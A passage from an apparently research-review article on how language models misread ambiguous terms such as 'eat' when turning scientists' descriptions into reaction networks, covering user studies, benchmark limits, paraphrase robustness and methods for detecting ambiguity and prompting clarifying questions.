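The prey births and the hunter deaths are right. The second line creates prey from nothing, which P5 had not mentioned. The third line is reading C. Its second hunter is justified, because P5 wrote that hunters reproduce by eating, but the surviving prey is plainly an error. P5's wording may have contributed, since its main verb was "reproduces" and it mentioned eating only as the means, but eating prey must still reduce their number. "Slight deviations" understates the problem, because hunting never reduces the prey in this network.

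P5 objected that prey don't appear from nothing and that a hunter consumes the prey it eats. The new output switched off the invented reaction by setting its rate to 0, and translated eating as hunter + prey → hunter, which is reading A. Removing the prey is justified, since P5 had just asked for it, but removing the second hunter is not, because P5 had never withdrawn the statement that hunters reproduce by eating.

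This change may have little to do with the word "eat". The new output also left out the prey births and the hunter deaths, which suggests that the language model translated the correction as if it were a complete description. Read on its own, the correction fits reading A quite well.

P5 then asked the model to delete the first rule. The model deleted the word "prey" from the rule, left an arrow with nothing on either side, and dropped the predation reaction.

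In the last attempt, P5 explained that when a hunter eats a prey, two hunters and no prey remain. The model then used reading B, but added a stray plus sign that breaks the syntax and a new reaction in which prey die on their own. Reading B is justified here, although P5 had by then described the result so exactly that "eat" no longer needed interpreting. The births and deaths from the original description were still missing, so although the network would run without the plus sign, the prey could only decline and the hunters could never die.

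P5's complex model was about a wumpus, a cave monster from a well-known textbook on artificial intelligence. The language model turned each of P5's five sentences into one reaction:

| What P5 described | Reaction in the output |
|---|---|
| Wumpuses eat agents | wumpus + agent → wumpus |
| Agents collect gold | agent → gold |
| The gold of an eaten agent stays behind | agent + wumpus → wumpus + gold |
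| Wumpuses can appear from nothing | → wumpus |
| Agents can kill wumpuses | agent + wumpus → agent |

The first reaction uses reading A of "eat", which is justified because P5 mentioned no breeding and named another source of wumpuses. The third reaction treats the eater and the victim in the same way and adds the gold, so by itself it is justified too.

Together, though, these two reactions count one event twice. If each has the rate P5 intended, agents die twice as fast as they should, and only half of the deaths leave gold. The network would need to distinguish agents that carry gold from those that don't, and Kreikemeyer and colleagues suggest that collecting should produce a separate species, agent_gold. The translation of "collect" instead turns the agent into gold, which is a plain error. The reactions for wumpuses appearing and dying are right.

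P5's descriptions justify one of the differences between hunters and wumpuses. Hunters multiply by eating and wumpuses don't, because P5 described only hunters that way. Nothing justifies the difference in what happened to their victims, where the prey at first survived and the agents died.

### Corrections and a stray rate

The word "infect" caused similar trouble in P3's infection model. The first output was Infected + healthy → Infected, in which the healthy person disappears. It has the same form as a fox eating a rat in the training data. In the complex description, P3 added that infecting others does not change the status of the infected people. The output then had one infected and one healthy person on each side of the arrow, so the reaction changed nothing. P3's remark is also true of the correct reaction, S + I → 2I, so it doesn't justify either output.

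Several messages later, P3 described a disease with a latent stage, in which infected people recover or die at rates of "05." and 0.6. In the output, infected people left the model at rates of 5.2 and 0.6. The number 5.2 was not in that message, but P3 had used it as a recovery rate earlier in the conversation. Kreikemeyer and colleagues attribute its return to the language model taking earlier prompts and answers into account. The typing error probably contributed, since "05." is an unusual way to write a number.

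If P3 meant 0.5, people stay infected for an average of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.6), or about 0.9 units of time, and 55% of them die. With 5.2, they stay infected for less than 0.2 units on average and 10% die. Either result could be true of some disease, so the curves alone might not reveal the error. A controlled test would be to submit P3's last description in a new conversation, typing error included, and see whether the 5.2 disappears.

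P4 also found that the phrase for reversible binding, which had come out correctly in the simple model, came out wrong in the complex one, where there was more text around it.

Most attempts to fix such errors by talking to the system failed. P1 and P3 never got a correct version of their simple models this way, and P5 needed four messages to get one reaction partly right. Retyping the whole description with improved wording usually worked better. The training data consisted of single requests and answers. The group used three handwritten dialogues with corrections only to decide when to stop the training, hoping that the language model would keep its general ability to converse. They suspect that fine-tuning damaged this ability. A system like this would gain little from asking what "eat" means, because the answer could easily cause the system to lose the rest of the user's model.

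### "Produces" and the two requests

There is much less evidence on "produces", which appears by itself only once in the published transcripts, and there it is a slip. P2 described a chain in which each substance reacts with L to give the next, up to the ninth. The output continued the pattern correctly over eight reactions but put L on both sides of each arrow. P2 wanted L used up, so getting from the first substance to the ninth should take eight units of L instead of none.

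P2 first asked the system to remove the Ls on the right side, and the output didn't change. P2 then requested the same change by asking it to remove "the L from the produces", meaning the products, and that worked. We can't learn anything about the verb from either request.

The other candidate is the three-step test pathway, in which the language model used up M1 where the reference answer keeps it. The model treated the parallel reactions the same way, so its reading was consistent, though it disagreed with the reference. Kreikemeyer and colleagues print the reactions for this test without the English description, so we can't tell which verb led to the mismatch. We therefore have no documented case here of a language model reading "produces" in two ways, only an inference from what happened with "eat" that it might.

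The remark about "eat" comes from the part of the interviews where participants reported what they had learned, including that some words are interpreted differently in different contexts. The paper doesn't attribute it to a particular participant. When later asked what would have to change, participants requested that the system interpret the same term "deterministically" or, failing that, recognise ambiguous formulations and "re-confirm with the user". They also wanted it to understand more domain concepts, including production.

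Following the request for determinism literally would make the system worse. If "eat" always had the same reaction, either the wumpus would multiply when it shouldn't or the hunters wouldn't multiply when they should. The participants probably wanted a term to get the same reading whenever the relevant facts are the same, which the test above measures. Confirming with the user is for cases where those facts don't determine the reading.

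Interviews with five scientists using one small language model can show that changes of reading happen, but not how often. The interviewers didn't repeat descriptions or vary one thing at a time, and they published only selected transcripts.

### Why the benchmark could not show this

The group's 200-item test could not have revealed any of this. Kreikemeyer and colleagues tied each sentence template to one class of reaction, so "predator hunts prey" always means reading A. Because their generator chose the accompanying events at random, the sentences around a predation sentence never affect how it should be read.

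A language model that writes A for every predator gets full marks for predation. A model that would also recognise a Lotka-Volterra description and write B scores no higher, because no item requires it. The test also can't show the effect of an earlier conversation, because each item is a single request. To detect inconsistency, a benchmark would have to put the same predation sentence into several descriptions, including some in which the right reading changes.

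Average accuracy can also stay the same while results on individual items change. At temperatures above 0, the group repeated the whole test until they knew the average accuracy to within two percentage points. Two runs could both score 75%, with 150 of the 200 items right, and still differ on 100 items if the 50 failures in one run were all successes in the other.

*LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) reports real figures of this kind for economic scenarios that a GPT-5 model generated twice with identical settings. Only 53.9% of the 836 matched growth shocks were identical in both runs, but the average growth rates were nearly the same, at −2.635% and −2.642%. Most of the individual differences must have been small, since the growth shocks in the two runs had a correlation of 0.979. A change in a whole-number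 coefficient matters more, because the number of wolves on the right side of a reaction can't change by less than one.

### What temperature 0 fixes

Setting the temperature to 0 makes repeated runs of the same prompt agree, but this is not the determinism that the participants asked for. It can also increase the disagreement between descriptions of the same facts. Suppose reading B scores 0.1 higher than reading A in one description, and A scores 0.1 higher than B in a second description with the same facts in a different order. At temperature 1, the language model writes B in 52% of runs for the first description and 48% for the second, so the order of the facts hardly matters. At temperature 0, it always writes B for the first and A for the second. Someone who only repeated each prompt would see perfect agreement and might conclude that the reading was stable.

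The temperature can't always be changed either. The GPT-5 family accepts only a temperature of 1, according to the study of economic scenarios. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) had six language models write code for a data analysis at four temperatures and found differences even between runs with the same settings. Some of the language models excluded files or parsed years differently, which are choices about what the data mean.

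### Tests of newer language models

No one seems to have run the full test on reaction networks with a current language model. The closest study in subject is *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), in which Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet planned the analysis of physics experiments. For each of two systems, the researchers generated 30 research plans from the same document. The plans shared a consistent core of candidate models and analysis steps. Fable usually listed more candidates than Sonnet but rarely included an effect that Sonnet had missed. This consistency is encouraging about random variation, but it doesn't show whether a reworded document would have led to the same plans. Listing several candidate models is also easier to do consistently than committing to one.

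Studies that vary the wording come mostly from mathematics, where language models translate theorems into Lean 4, a formal language in which a computer can check statements and proofs. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (Feng, Lou and Sharma, 2026) reworded theorems with 60 fixed rules that left the formulas untouched. One rule turns "if P then Q" into "whenever P, Q". The study tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, and three smaller open models.

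Feng and colleagues first sent each OpenAI model 50 pairs of identical requests, and the two outputs in every pair matched exactly. When the wording differed within a pair, the two formal statements were equivalent in only 19 to 56% of pairs, depending on the model and the problem set. So changes in wording that should not have mattered often changed the meaning of these models' output.

Most of the instability came from invalid code in at least one of the two outputs, not from a change of reading. For example, when "if" became "implies" in a theorem about simple groups, o1 replaced a correct name from Lean's library with one that doesn't exist. When both outputs were valid, they were nearly identical, with an average structural similarity of 0.934 out of 1.

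The percentages need some caution. Feng and colleagues count invalid code as not equivalent but report that both outputs were valid in at most 21% of pairs, so by their definitions no more than 21% could have been equivalent.

In one printed example, the meaning did change. The theorem says that the whole numbers modulo n, for n above 1, are not a group under multiplication. (A group is a set with an operation that, among other things, lets one undo every element.) o3 wrote that no group structure exists on these numbers when the opening was "Prove that", and that some number has no multiplicative inverse when it was "We show that".

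Feng and colleagues score the second version as the failure because it is weaker than the first, and the first matches the reference answer. But the first version is false, since these numbers form a group under addition modulo n. The second is true, and is the usual reason they don't form a group under multiplication. The change of reading is still an inconsistency, because "We show that" has no bearing on the mathematics. But the language model happened to move from a wrong reading to a better one, and the benchmark, which has a single reference answer, counted this as a loss.

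It is unclear how far these results carry over to scientific models. Lean rejects much bad output, so many failures are obvious. The Rostock language has few rules to break, so a similar disturbance there would probably produce a valid network with a different reaction in it. An older study, *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025), also found that GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were sensitive to paraphrase, but it did not sort the errors by kind.

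Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested whether the output stays correct when only the style changes, and whether it changes when the content does. They had language models rewrite theorems and their proofs in four styles, two of which reorganised the proof into numbered steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro translated between 17.2% and 22.5% of a set of competition problems into Lean 4 fully correctly, depending on the style. Some of that spread is probably chance, because each version had only one run. In a follow-up with eight runs per version, style still had a small but consistent effect on a language model trained specifically for this task.

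The results were far worse when the content changed. Gui and colleagues altered a single number, symbol or step, which often made the proof wrong. In one example, a proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, and the altered version has 2x = 16. A faithful translation would keep the 16, so that Lean could expose the mistake. When they altered a number in the proofs of the competition problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the altered number in only 4.1% of the outputs they could classify and restored the original in the other 95.9%. Altered numbers in the theorem itself were kept more often, in 22.8% of cases.

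The instructions asked for Lean code that compiles, which may have encouraged the repairs, and Gui and colleagues suggest that other prompts might do better. A helpful mathematician would also restore the 14. In scientific modelling, though, an odd assumption is often deliberate. An ecologist who wants foxes that eat rabbits and never breed could get a network in which the language model has added breeding without saying so.

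## How a system can detect an ambiguous term

A language model that adds breeding to the foxes without mentioning it has made a choice that the ecologist should have made. To ask the ecologist instead, the system must first detect that the description allows more than one reaction network. It can miss an ambiguous term, so that the simulation runs on a guess, or raise a false alarm about a clear sentence and waste the user's time.

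No one seems to have tested a detector on reaction networks. The nearest tests come from question answering, code generation and text-to-SQL, which translates plain-language questions into database queries. These studies usually call an input ambiguous if it has several acceptable outputs, so an underspecified term like "eat" would count.

### Asking the language model

The simplest way to detect ambiguity is to ask the language model whether a sentence is ambiguous. Su and Cardie (2026) tested this in *Knowing but Not Showing* with ten language models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions for which annotators wrote out the possible meanings. Most of the models did fairly well on the 575 ambiguous questions, often recognising 60 to 80% of them, but noticeably worse on the 425 clear ones, many of which they called ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, classifying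 roughly 90% of the clear questions correctly but only 15 to 27% of the ambiguous ones.

A system can catch most ambiguous questions by calling most questions ambiguous. A program that ignored the question and answered "ambiguous" at random 70% of the time would catch 70% of the ambiguous questions but get only 30% of the clear ones right. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gives 0.5. On two sets of text questions, asking three fairly small language models outright whether a question was ambiguous gave AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55. Larger models may do better, but the newest model in Su and Cardie's study was GPT-4.1, so neither result is much evidence about current language models.

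When Su and Cardie added Wikipedia passages, accuracy rose on the clear questions but stayed flat or fell on the ambiguous ones. The passages seem to have signaled that a question had an answer, whether or not they settled its meaning. A long description of a pasture might likewise make "eat" seem clear, even if it never mentions wolf births.

A prompt that lists types of ambiguity should work better. *AmbiSQL* (2025) describes a text-to-SQL system in which the language model uses such a list to find and classify doubtful phrases. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) uses a similar list for questions about patient records. The list includes age, because "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" could refer to age today or at diagnosis. It also includes whether to count patients or records. A list for reaction networks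 could include whether the thing eaten disappears and whether the eater multiplies. It would catch only the ambiguities its writers anticipated, but these two are easy to anticipate.

### Measuring the spread of repeated outputs

Another approach is to group repeated outputs by meaning, as in the test for inconsistency, and measure how evenly they spread over the groups. The usual measure is semantic entropy:

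semantic entropy = −(the sum of pₖ · log₂ pₖ over all groups)

Here pₖ is the share of outputs in group k. Suppose ten runs on the pasture description translate "wolves eat sheep" with reading B six times (the sheep becomes a second wolf), reading A three times (the number of wolves stays the same) and reading C once (the sheep survives). The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy is

0.6 · 0.74 + 0.3 · 1.74 + 0.1 · 3.32 ≈ 1.3 bits

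An even split over three groups would give an entropy of about 1.6 bits, the maximum for three. If all ten runs give reading B, the only share is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the entropy is also 0. This detector would then miss the ambiguity, although the sentence is as ambiguous as before.

Ten identical outputs are also weak evidence that the language model would produce only one reading. If it writes B with a probability of 90%, ten runs all give B about 35% of the time. At 95% confidence, ten identical outputs show only that the other readings have a combined probability of at most 26%. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, calculate that lowering this limit to 1% takes about 300 runs. For 378 short programming tasks, they estimate that this would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $13 for ten runs. Reaction networks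 would probably cost less because they are only a few lines long.

The method also needs a temperature above 0, because at 0 the entropy is zero for every sentence. A system could sample at a higher temperature to look for ambiguity and then write the final network at a low one.

### When two networks are the same

The entropy depends on what counts as the same output. For free text, a common method is to have a second language model group answers that it judges to imply each other. This works poorly on code because, according to *Functional Entropy* (2026), the model tends to put all the programs into one group, which makes the entropy zero whether or not the code is right. Grouping programs by what they do produced many more groups, especially for Python and SQL.

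No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave the same way, so studies such as *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) run programs on a list of test inputs and group the programs that give identical results. Reaction networks are easier to compare because, under mass action, one can do it without running them. This comparison should ignore three kinds of difference.

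The order of the species and reactions doesn't matter, nor does writing "wolf + wolf" for "2 wolves". Kreikemeyer and colleagues' scoring program already ignores most such differences, including "male_wolf" for "wolf_male". A program that groups outputs must also detect extra reactions, or it could put a network with an invented reaction in the wrong group.

Two runs may use different names for the same animal, such as "wolf" and "W". The program can look for a renaming that turns one network into the other, but it has to keep track of which name stands for which animal. If it could swap wolves and sheep freely, it would treat a pasture where wolves eat sheep as equivalent to one where sheep eat wolves, as long as the births and deaths were swapped too.

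**Behaviour.** Two networks with different reactions can have the same equations. Suppose an output contains both reading A and reading C, each with rate constant 0.1. The first removes sheep at 0.1 · S · W and the second adds wolves at 0.1 · S · W. Together they give the same equations as reading B. A program can check this by adding up the terms for each species and comparing the coefficients. The two networks still differ if reactions happen at random moments, because a sheep can then die without a wolf being born. Whether they belong in one group depends on the kind of simulation the scientist wants.

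Matching is harder when one output divides wolves into males and females and another doesn't. *Forward and Backward Bisimulations for Chemical Reaction Networks* (Cardelli, Tribastone and colleagues, 2015) defines relations that reduce a network to a smaller one by grouping its species. In some cases this might show that the larger network behaves like the smaller one.

Grouping readings by their results in test runs would be riskier, because different readings can produce the same results. If the test starts without wolves, readings A, B and C all give the same growing flock. For "A produces B", a short run with a 10% tolerance would not distinguish A → A + B from A → B.

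To test whether "eat" is ambiguous, the program should ignore the rates and compare only the reactions that come from the sentence containing "eat". If ten runs all use reading B but invent ten different rate constants, an exact comparison gives ten groups and 3.3 bits, far more than the 1.3 bits in the example where the readings differed. Entropy also doesn't measure how far apart the groups are. An even split between rate constants of 0.100 and 0.101 scores 1 bit, the same as an even split between readings A and C. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) addresses this by including the distances between groups in the score.

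### Misses and false alarms in sampling

Ten runs of an unclear instruction often produce equivalent outputs. Richter and Papadakis gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B short Python exercises that were deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. For 50 to 73% of these exercises, all ten runs produced programs that behaved identically on the benchmark's tests. With 25 runs, the figure was still 24 to 62%.

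Agreement is harmless when the shared reading is right, but all ten programs agreed and were wrong for 23 to 55% of the altered exercises, compared with 10 to 11% of the exercises in their original wording. Some of these failures may be ordinary programming errors, but the increase must come from the altered descriptions. The same problem occurred with an unaltered exercise that asks for the maximum value in a list of numbers and text. Claude consistently returned the largest number, but the exercise's tests expected the largest integer.

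Raising GPT-4.1-mini's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 only reduced the share of unanimous wrong answers on the original exercises from 15.1% to 10.3%. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports a related result for factual questions. Several uncertainty scores for Gemma 3 12B were lower on ambiguous questions than on questions the model got wrong, because it tended to settle on one interpretation.

Comparing repeated runs would probably work poorly for detecting ambiguity with the Rostock group's fine-tuned Mistral, which had learned only reading A for predation. Ten runs on "wolves hunt sheep" might well all give A.

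Sampling also produces false alarms, since outputs can vary for reasons unrelated to the sentence. According to *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), the code-generation system ClarifyGPT treats a request as ambiguous whenever the entropy is above zero. Under that rule, one erroneous output in ten runs is enough to flag a clear request.

Rewording an ambiguous sentence before each run can make the answers vary more. If a language model does the rewording, it may remove the ambiguity. For example, the rewording "Wolves live off sheep and raise their cubs on them" already favours a reading with births. Chen and colleagues therefore use fixed rules that don't involve understanding the question. The rules swap in dictionary synonyms, expand contractions or add an opening such as "Hey so", and the program then measures the spread of all the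 answers together. On the two sets of text questions, this method scored between 0.50 and 0.65, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for semantic entropy without rewording. Scores improved on average, but the improvement isn't reliable.

Rewording an instruction to detect ambiguity will probably work less well in scientific modelling, for two reasons. First, a dictionary synonym can destroy a technical meaning, for example by turning "the cell expresses the gene" into "the cell states the gene". Second, the output can change because of a fault in the language model. When Feng and colleagues reworded theorems, the formal output often changed even though the mathematics was precise. Asking the user about the sentence would not help in such cases.

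### Separating ambiguity from instability

Ziletti and D'Ambrosi try to tell whether differing answers come from an ambiguous question or an unstable language model. They have a language model spell out several readings of the question, then generate several database queries for each. In the pasture example, one version might add "and a new wolf is born each time" and another "and the number of wolves does not change". If every run of the first version gives reading B and every run of the second gives reading A, the answers differed because the original question was ambiguous. If both versions give a mixture of A and B, the language model is unstable even when the wording is explicit.

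Their system calculates one score for each source of spread. The ambiguity score is an entropy computed from the similarities between the spelled-out readings. For the instability score, one might subtract the ambiguity score from the total, but with the kind of entropy they use this gave negative values in 37 to 60% of cases. They instead remove the readings' contribution from the table of similarities between answers:

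S = W_RR − W_RI · (W_II + εI)⁻¹ · W_IR

W_RR holds the similarities between answers, W_II those between readings, and W_IR and W_RI record which answer came from which reading. The small number ε only ensures that the inverse exists. S contains only the similarity between answers that the readings don't account for, and the entropy of S is the instability score.

With readings prepared in advance for 109 clinical questions, the instability score predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.762, against 0.600 for the spread of all answers together. When the system had to find the readings itself, the instability score's AUROC was 0.648, against 0.687 for the overall spread, a difference that could be chance. Having both scores was still useful, since answers were wrong in 8.9% of cases where both were high and 1.5% where both were low. These figures measure how well the scores predict errors,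 but not whether questions with a high ambiguity score really were ambiguous, which a system needs to know before it questions a user.

### From an answer to a clarification and back

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful account of what a spelled-out reading has to achieve. It starts by separating two quantities that other work had mostly treated as one. **World ambiguity** is the number of different correct answers an input allows, and **model ambiguity** is the number of those answers a particular language model can give.

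Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film, so the world ambiguity is 2. If a language model has learned about only one of the films, its model ambiguity is 1.

A clarification rewrites the question so that one meaning remains. It has to meet three conditions:

1. **Uniqueness:** it has exactly one answer.
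2. **Faithfulness:** that answer is also a correct answer to the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" has one answer but fails this condition.
3. **Answer equivalence:** two clarifications with the same answer count as the same, however different their wording.

Uniqueness gives each clarification a single answer, faithfulness makes that answer correct, and answer equivalence prevents two classes of clarifications from sharing an answer. If every correct answer also has at least one clarification, each correct answer is paired with exactly one class. Answering a clarification derived from a correct answer should therefore give that same answer.

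Tang and colleagues turn this into a test called CircleClar. For factual questions, it works as follows:

1. The language model lists all plausible answers, six times over, and the program merges duplicates.
2. For each candidate answer, the language model writes a clarification that should lead to it.
3. The language model answers each clarification ten times.
4. The program keeps a candidate if it is the most frequent answer to its own clarification and makes up at least 60% of the ten.

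If two or more candidate answers remain, the question is ambiguous for that language model. Suppose the model had wrongly listed Bill Murray, who voiced the bear in the 2016 film. Given a clarification that the question is about the snake in that film, the model should answer Scarlett Johansson, which would eliminate Murray.

### The cycle applied to the wolves

Here is the same procedure for "wolves eat sheep", as an illustration with invented counts. The answers are now reactions.

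| Candidate | Clarification | Runs that return to the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| A: sheep + wolf → wolf | Wolves eat sheep, and eating does not change the number of wolves. | 10 of 10 |
| B: sheep + wolf → 2 wolves | Each time a wolf eats a sheep, the sheep disappears and one wolf is born. | 9 of 10 |
| C: sheep + wolf → sheep + 2 wolves | Each time a wolf eats from a sheep, one wolf is born and the sheep survives. | 9 of 10 |
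| sheep → nothing | Sheep disappear because wolves eat them. | 2 of 10 |

The last candidate drops out because most runs put a wolf into the reaction. Readings A, B and C remain, so the procedure correctly reports an ambiguity. This works only if the clarifications are quite specific. "Wolves multiply when they eat sheep" would fail the uniqueness condition because it doesn't specify how many sheep it takes to add a wolf.

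But reading C shouldn't be on the list, because it contradicts the sentence. It violates faithfulness, which the cycle doesn't directly test. With factual questions, the facts rule out many bad candidates, as they did with Bill Murray. In translation, a clarification can describe almost any reaction precisely enough for a strong language model to recover it, so nearly every candidate would pass, including silly ones. A system for reaction networks would need to check each clarification separately against the original sentence.

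World ambiguity matters to the ecologist even when there is no model ambiguity. If a language model can produce only reading A, the ecologist who wanted B gets the wrong model without a warning. Tang and colleagues argue that a language model with only one available answer has no alternative to act on, which is reasonable for trivia but does not solve the ecologist's problem.

### Results on AmbigQA and AMBROSIA

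Tang and colleagues tested the procedure on 1,000 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, 100 questions that they had checked and corrected by hand, and 96 requests from AMBROSIA, a text-to-SQL benchmark. *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) contains 846 databases in which a question can have two or more SQL translations with different results. In "Show screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire contract", for example, the contract may apply to both groups or only to the editors. In another type of question, a "banking institution" may be a bank, a branch or both. Saparina and Lapata call this type vagueness, but it is closer to underspecification, and it is the benchmark's closest match to "eat". They left out words with several distinct meanings, so results on the benchmark can't show whether a detector would flag "cell" when it may mean a square of the grid.

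The comparison included three simpler methods. The first samples 50 answers, and the second asks once for a list of all plausible answers. The third, an earlier method called ICE, writes several clarifications and collects the answers to them without checking that each answer comes up again. The score is F1, which combines the share of listed answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are listed.

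| Questions | Language model | 50 samples | One list | ICE | CircleClar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, corrected | GPT-5.4-mini | 55.5 | 59.4 | 63.9 | 74.1 |
| AmbigQA, corrected | GPT-5.5 | 61.8 | 68.5 | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| AmbigQA, original | GPT-5.4-mini | 39.6 | 38.3 | 55.2 | 46.6 |
| AmbigQA, original | GPT-5.5 | 44.8 | 46.9 | 69.0 | 49.3 |
| AMBROSIA | GPT-5.4-mini | 36.1 | 53.3 | 41.8 | 56.4 |
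| AMBROSIA | GPT-5.5 | 45.5 | 52.0 | 48.0 | 48.6 |

CircleClar had the best score in seven of twelve combinations of language model and question set, including most of those with two smaller Qwen models. With GPT-5.5 it never came first, and on AMBROSIA a single request for a list did better. ICE had an advantage because Tang and colleagues chose its cut-off separately for each combination to maximise its score. CircleClar may also have had an advantage, because they used a similar test of returning answers to decide which answers each language model could give.

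With GPT-5.5, one list of alternatives beat 50 samples on all three sets. A strong language model can apparently name alternatives that it rarely produces when asked for a single answer. A list is therefore a better starting point than sampling, and it takes only one run.

Tang and colleagues tested for false alarms on 100 questions that each had a single answer. CircleClar returned exactly the right set for 84 of them with GPT-5.5, 80 with GPT-5.4-mini and 67 or 68 with the Qwen models. Some of the failures will have been wrong or missing answers rather than false alarms, so the false alarm rate for GPT-5.5 is probably below 16%.

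The hand-corrected set exists because the AmbigQA labels are unreliable. For instance, annotators marked "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" as ambiguous and listed a different answer for each of several years. Su and Cardie's percentages depend on the same labels.

### Demanding a rival reading

If a language model keeps giving the same reading, a system can forbid that reading and ask for another. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for text-to-SQL with a system called AIR. AIR first prompts the language model for the most likely reading, then shows it that reading and asks for a different one that the wording supports. It turns both readings into SQL, runs the queries, and drops one reading if the results are the same. In "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas", the price could apply to both kinds of business or only to the first, and the queries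 return two and six rows respectively. AIR then reports both results and asks the user which one they meant.

On 440 AMBROSIA questions, 309 of them unambiguous, AIR with Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned more results than the reference answers contain for 33% of questions. IntentRL, the best earlier system, always writes five queries and returned too many results for 76%. But IntentRL found every reference result for 82% of questions, compared with 76% for AIR. AIR's results matched the reference answers exactly for 49% of questions, compared with 20% for IntentRL.

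The language model assigns a confidence to each rival reading, and the system discards readings below a threshold. This threshold controls the balance between misses and false alarms. When Yin and colleagues accepted every rival reading, recall was 0.827 and precision 0.705. When they rejected every rival reading, recall fell to 0.722 and precision rose to 0.862. They recommend a low threshold where misses have serious consequences, since a false alarm only adds one extra question.

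Some of the apparent errors are debatable. For rooms that "can accommodate 500 people", the reference answer requires a size of exactly 500, so AIR lost credit for including larger rooms. A real miss that is more worrying for domain terms came when a user asked what experience a job requires. The database lists both minimum and preferred years, but AIR found only the minimum. The ordinary meaning of "experience" leaves open a detail needed to query the database, much as the ordinary meaning of "eat" does in a reaction network.

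The check for different results also needs a database to run the queries on. A reaction network often has placeholders instead of rates and no starting counts, so it can't be run yet. The system could compare the equations instead, but almost every sentence in a scientific description leaves something open. For example, "Wolves die" doesn't specify whether hungry wolves die sooner. A language model prompted to find a rival reading could easily propose that they do, and the system would flag the sentence because the equations differ. To avoid flagging everything, it would have to judge which alternatives a modeller might seriously want, and AIR bases that judgement on the confidence the language model assigns to its own suggestion.

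## Whether language models ask when they are unsure

Detecting an ambiguous term helps the ecologist only if the system then asks about it. A language model can call a question ambiguous when asked to judge it, yet answer the same question in another conversation without mentioning the ambiguity. Su and Cardie measured how often this happens.

They also instructed the same ten language models to answer the 1,000 AmbigQA questions from their test of ambiguity judgements. GPT-5-nano then labelled whether each reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question, which asks the user which reading is meant. A reply could contain more than one of these. On the 575 ambiguous questions, between 0.2% and 4.9% of replies contained a clarifying question, depending on the model. The table gives the figures for six of the models.

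| Language model | Ambiguous questions it recognised when asked to judge | Asked on ambiguous questions | Asked on clear questions | Asked on ambiguous questions with Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 2.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 2.4% |
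| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 1.0% |

GPT-4.1 recognised about three quarters of the ambiguous questions but asked the user about only two of the 575. Claude Haiku asked most often, but slightly more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones, so its questions had little to do with ambiguity. Only Claude Sonnet asked clearly more often where a question was needed. (Su and Cardie call the Claude models version 3.5, though one of their tables lists identifiers of version 4.5.)

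The labels are noisy. By Su and Cardie's definitions, about 99% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions should count as answers only, but GPT-5-nano labelled 92% that way. Even if every mislabelled reply had contained a clarifying question, GPT-4.1 would have asked less than a tenth of the time.

Su and Cardie describe this pattern as "knowing but not showing", which slightly overstates how well the models recognize ambiguity. GPT-4.1 also labeled 52% of the clear questions ambiguous. If it had asked for clarification whenever it labeled a question ambiguous, it would have done so for 434 ambiguous questions and 220 clear ones, so a third of its requests would have been unnecessary.

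### Why passages reduced asking further

Adding Wikipedia passages to the prompt lowered the already low rates for most of the models, probably because the passages acted as a sign that the question had an answer, as in the test of ambiguity judgements. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 53% to 59% with passages. But a passage about one film adaptation makes it easy to name an actor from that film, even if the user had another version in mind.

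The passages reduced needless clarifying questions more than useful ones. Claude Haiku's rate of asking for clarification fell from 5.4% to 0.5% on clear questions and from 4.9% to 2.4% on ambiguous ones.

The instruction to answer probably discouraged asking too, but removing it might not have changed much. An appendix gives accuracies for runs with a setting called "refuse_if_ambiguous", which presumably told the model to refuse ambiguous questions. GPT-4.1 still answered 52% of the ambiguous questions correctly in these runs. If it had refused every question that it called ambiguous in the other test, it could have answered at most about 25% of them correctly, so it seems that it mostly did not follow the instruction to refuse.

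### Asking without an invitation

The newest of those ten models is well over a year old, but newer ones also tend to answer before asking. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four language models talk to a simulated user about ambiguous factual questions, database queries and charts. The user has a short list of preferences, for example that "senior" employees are those with a higher rank, not the older ones. If the model answers on a wrong assumption, the user corrects it. If the model asks about a listed preference, the user states it. The user answers any other question by telling the model to use its best judgement.

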